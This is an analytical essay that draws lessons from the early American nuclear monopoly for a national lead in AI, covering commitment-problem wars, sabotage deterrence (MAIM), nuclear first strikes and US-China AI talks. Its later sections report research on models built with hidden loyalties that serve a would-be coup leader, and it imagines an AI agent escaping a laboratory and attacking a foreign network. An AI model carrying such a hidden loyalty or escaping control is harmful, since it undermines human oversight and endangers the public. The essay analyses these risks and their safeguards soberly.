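The American arsenal was far smaller than most people assumed. The United States had 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. They were stored in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The figures were so secret that President Truman apparently did not learn them until April 1947, and they shocked him.

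American officials still hoped the bomb would give them influence. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union more cooperative over Romania and Bulgaria, which Soviet troops occupied. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. By early 1948 communists ruled nearly all of Eastern Europe.

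In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, and newspapers took them for atomic bombers, although none had been modified to carry the bomb. Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months, while the Western powers flew in more than 2 million tons of supplies. The bomb may be why Soviet fighters didn't shoot down the transport aircraft, but Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war.

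The bomb gained the United States so little partly because the Soviet army already occupied the countries in dispute and could have overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attacks would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by themselves force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing.

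Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of the bomb. Truman rejected preventive war. In September 1950 the air force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

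The United States also offered to trade the monopoly for international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would inspect all countries, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed destroying all existing bombs first and setting up controls later. Neither side accepted the other's plan.

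Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A better order of steps might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and probably meant to finish it.

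The monopoly ended sooner than the Americans expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the next month, and American aircraft picked up the fallout a few days later.

This history suggests that the country with the best AI may also overestimate how long it will stay ahead and how much its rivals will concede. Plants that make advanced chips, like uranium plants, are expensive and hard to hide, so an agreement like Baruch's could at least start with them.

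The comparison fails in other ways. AI raises income and speeds up research on AI, whereas a stock of atomic bombs did not make the United States richer or help it invent the next weapon. The bomb was also too destructive for most purposes, but a state could use AI on a small scale, for example to break into a rival's networks without starting a war. That makes a lead in AI more useful than the nuclear monopoly was. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1946, while China now has hundreds and Russia has thousands.

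### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

Groves wanted to act before the American advantage disappeared. The political scientist James Fearon gave a general explanation for wars started for this reason in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which Robert Powell developed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War is wasteful, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer to settle on those terms without fighting. But a rising state has a commitment problem. It can't bind itself to keep such a bargain after it has become stronger, because no court or police force could make it.

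Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. If they fought today, each could expect to get half of it but would lose 20 in the fighting. In a few years, one of them will be strong enough to take 90. The rising state offers to settle for 60 forever.

| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| They fight now | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| They agree, and the rising state keeps its word | 40 | 60 |
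| They agree, and the rising state later breaks its word | 10 | 90 |

Both states would be better off with the agreement than with a war. But the declining state expects the other to break its word and leave it with 10, a loss of 40. It expects war to leave it with 30, a loss of only 20, so it fights. If it expected its share to fall only to 35, a loss of 15, it would keep the peace.

The rising state could try to compensate the declining state in advance. Suppose the disputed thing yields 100 every year, and the rising state gives up all of it in the first year. The declining state gets 100 once and 10 a year afterwards, compared with 30 a year if it fights. After four years it would have 130 if it accepted and 120 if it fought, but after five years it would have 140 and 150. The offer would therefore prevent war only if the declining state's government doesn't look far ahead.

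Nobody knows whether AI will shift power this much. If the declining state thinks the shift has a probability p, it can expect 50 − 40p from waiting, and war is better only when p is above one half. Sabotage can be better than waiting at a lower probability. If a covert attack loses the state 5 but has an even chance of preventing the shift, it saves 20p on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above a quarter. This calculation leaves out retaliation, which would make sabotage less attractive. Still, a crisis over AI seems more likely to begin with a cyberattack than with an invasion.

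Either side could expect to decline. A state that is behind may fear that it will never catch up. A state that is ahead may fear that it will lose its lead, and be tempted to use it before that happens, as Groves was.

The theory explains how such wars can start but would be a poor guide to how often they do. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing strength, and many historians think this made them more willing to fight. But Britain let the United States overtake it peacefully, Truman did not attack the Soviet Union, and the declining Soviet Union of the late 1980s gave up its hold on Eastern Europe without a war.

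*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. In its simplest model, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a first strike makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. Results like these depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses, so they are more useful for showing what would make sabotage rational than for predicting whether it will happen.

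Six runs of a crisis game about AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), give some idea of how officials might reason. Participants learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have built it already. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. Those who worried more about the dangers of the technology were readier to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The belief that a lead would last seems to have mattered a great deal, though participants in a game don't have to live with the results.

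### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect great powers to attack any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. A state might begin by secretly spoiling a rival's training runs, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally damage data centres or their power supply. If states expect such attacks, they don't have much reason to seek dominance.

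The idea is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, a state refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation, whereas under MAIM it refrains from building an AI system because it expects an attack before the system is finished.

The proposal depends on each country knowing what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold disputes that they can in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A country might overlook a real breakthrough, or attack a rival that was stockpiling chips only for an ordinary cloud service. Arnold adds that the spying needed for MAIM would look just like spying to steal the technology.

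The threshold is also unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that fully autonomous AI research would be a reasonable line, but it would be hard to detect when someone crossed it. Anthropic needed internal documents and messages to estimate how much of its research Claude led, and a foreign government would have to judge this from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a military response, and nobody has yet taken down its power grid. They also expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They think the race itself creates the danger of miscalculation, and that MAIM would reduce that danger by giving states a reason to accept inspections.

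In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He and two colleagues at RAND argued that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, and that their supply chains are fragile. This is true of today's training runs, but a state that feared attack could spread its computers among many sites, which would do it less harm than losing the race.

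Better protection of AI projects could make a crisis worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns that if these projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the threat of missile strikes would be the only deterrent left. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

Past sabotage of weapons programmes gives only limited support to MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on the German nuclear project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its arsenal anyway. An attack on China's or America's most valuable industry would be much more dangerous. Small, deniable sabotage between the two seems plausible, but it probably couldn't stop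 a project that either government was determined to finish.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own systems hard to destroy. He expects superintelligence to come gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would decide the contest. The commitment problem also applies to a promise not to attack, but well-protected data centres would make the promise easier to believe because a surprise attack would achieve less.

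### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A nuclear state is very hard to invade or dominate if it could destroy some of the attacker's cities after absorbing a first strike. To escape this threat, the attacker would have to destroy all of the state's weapons at once or stop nearly every one it launched. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that alone had superintelligence might be able to do this.

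Fearon doubts that a very large lead in AI would make a successful first strike possible. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that the attacker would have to find the other side's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers, then hit them all at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation.

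To be confident of destroying all of a country's launchers, an attacker must be nearly certain of destroying each one. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would destroy all of them only 37 percent of the time. Even with a 99.9 percent chance for each, at least one launcher would survive about one time in ten.

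A cyberattack is different because one flaw in a command system could disable many launchers at once. Fearon answers that states can keep these systems disconnected from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons physically. He is just as sceptical about perfect missile defence. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities or send them by sea, and Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo. Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the defender can use decoys and AI-assisted deception to make its weapons as hard to find as it likes.

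A state can take some of these countermeasures within months, such as building decoys and moving its launchers, but a new class of submarine takes a decade or more. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing if AI progress takes years than if a rival gains decades' worth of technology in a few months. A leader who wrongly feared a disarming strike might also attack first, because, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection, leaders act on what they think a rival can do.

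If nuclear deterrence holds, the declining state in the earlier example has less to fear. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's or South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. A country with nuclear weapons could fall far behind in AI without losing control of its own territory. It could still lose smaller contests, because nuclear threats are less believable when less is at stake. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which China uses better targeting to disable American forces in the Pacific. He worries more about AI helping terrorists make biological and chemical weapons than about one great power conquering another.

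### A government that needs fewer people

A lead in AI could also change how a government treats its own citizens. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly avoided using force. Enough members got inside to vote down the decree within three hours.

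Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A president or general could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into models that the army and civil service later adopt. Or a small group could get sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion and strategy, and use them to plan a takeover.

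AI already lets militaries do some work with fewer people, as the Maven system does for targeting. Those people still have to agree to do the work, but it is easier to find 20 loyal officers than 2,000.

The argument about taxpayers resembles an older one about oil. A government funded by oil needs less from its citizens, and the political scientist Michael Ross finds that this helps dictators stay in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when it finds oil probably matter a great deal. If most income came from data centres and robots, taxing their owners would raise the same questions.

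AI systems can't yet police a city, and a government that relied on them would still need people to run power stations and repair chips. Models can also refuse to help. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train models not to help anyone seize power, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the best systems. Competition between AI companies also helps, because one company's model can expose what another's is doing. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons suggests that a company can act as a check, but also that a government may punish it for doing so.

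A national lead would weaken some of these protections. A government afraid of losing its lead has a reason to put its best AI into one secret project, where few people could notice misuse. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, lists damage to liberal democracy among the dangers of a race to superintelligence, along with war and loss of control, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. If a small group took over the leading state, other countries would be too weak to do much about it.

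### The case for a concentrated lead

Some people think it would be safer for one state or alliance to be far ahead. Weaker states may be deterred from fighting if they have no hope of winning, and no two great powers fought each other directly in the two decades after the Cold War, when the United States was far ahead. But the United States did fight smaller countries. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro counted it as being at war in 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War.

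Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies should hold the lead in AI. He proposes that a coalition of them secure the supply of chips, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries in return for their support, until its adversaries found it better to join than to compete. Anthropic would profit if democracies raced to win, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Most people would rather live under a dominant alliance of democracies than a dominant dictatorship.

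The coalition would have to make its promises believable. In the 100-point example, the declining state would not fight if it could count on keeping 35, because war would leave it with 30. Sharing benefits might guarantee that much. But an adversary would remember that the United States cut off its own allies' access to two models in June 2026 without warning. The argument also assumes the leading democracies would stay democratic, which is less certain if AI makes coups easier.

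A lead could also give a developer time to work on safety. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be in front. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so American developers can't pause for long before others catch up. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that teams take more risks when more teams are competing. The risk also rose when teams knew how their rivals were doing, because close competitors then took less care over safety. This counts against MAIM, which needs rivals to watch each other closely.

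A country has to gain a lead before it can use that lead to work on safety. Its rivals see only that it is trying to get ahead, so they speed up too, and the lead may never become large enough. Sarah Kreps suggests in the RAND collection that a faster and more open race could be safer, because it would shorten the period in which neither side knows what the other can do. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that companies already cut corners under competitive pressure. His concern is better supported, because companies plainly do rush out products, whereas the openness Kreps describes would probably give way to secrecy as the stakes rose.

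An existing lead can make the world safer if the leading country uses it to act more cautiously and gives other countries a reason to accept it. Starting a race to gain such a lead is much harder to defend, because the race is dangerous from the start and helps only if the right country wins by a wide margin and then behaves well.

### What governments have done

The United States and China have begun to talk about these risks while continuing to compete. They discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the dialogue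 the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls it the "AI Dialogue".

The summit produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their militaries met in Washington in early November to discuss this, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026).

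An incident channel could prevent some of the mistakes that Arnold fears. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could quickly say that it was an accident. The channel would help only if the other side answered and believed the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

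Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

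China's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports alongside Bessent's, was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control, without mentioning military decisions. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the new commitment would be much broader if both sides meant what Bessent described. It would also be hard to check. An officer who approves a computer's targets every few seconds is involved in the decision, but foreign inspectors could not easily tell how much thought he gave each one.

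AI is difficult to verify because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that inspectors would have to see too many commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. Brundage suggests accounting for how countries use their computing power, so that little of it could go to a secret project. Either proposal would be easier to negotiate than Baruch's plan, because no country would have to hand over its whole industry.

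So far neither government has offered to limit its lead. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could hold AI back, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The chip dispute was unresolved when the presidents left Shenzhen, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expected to meet again in Miami in December.
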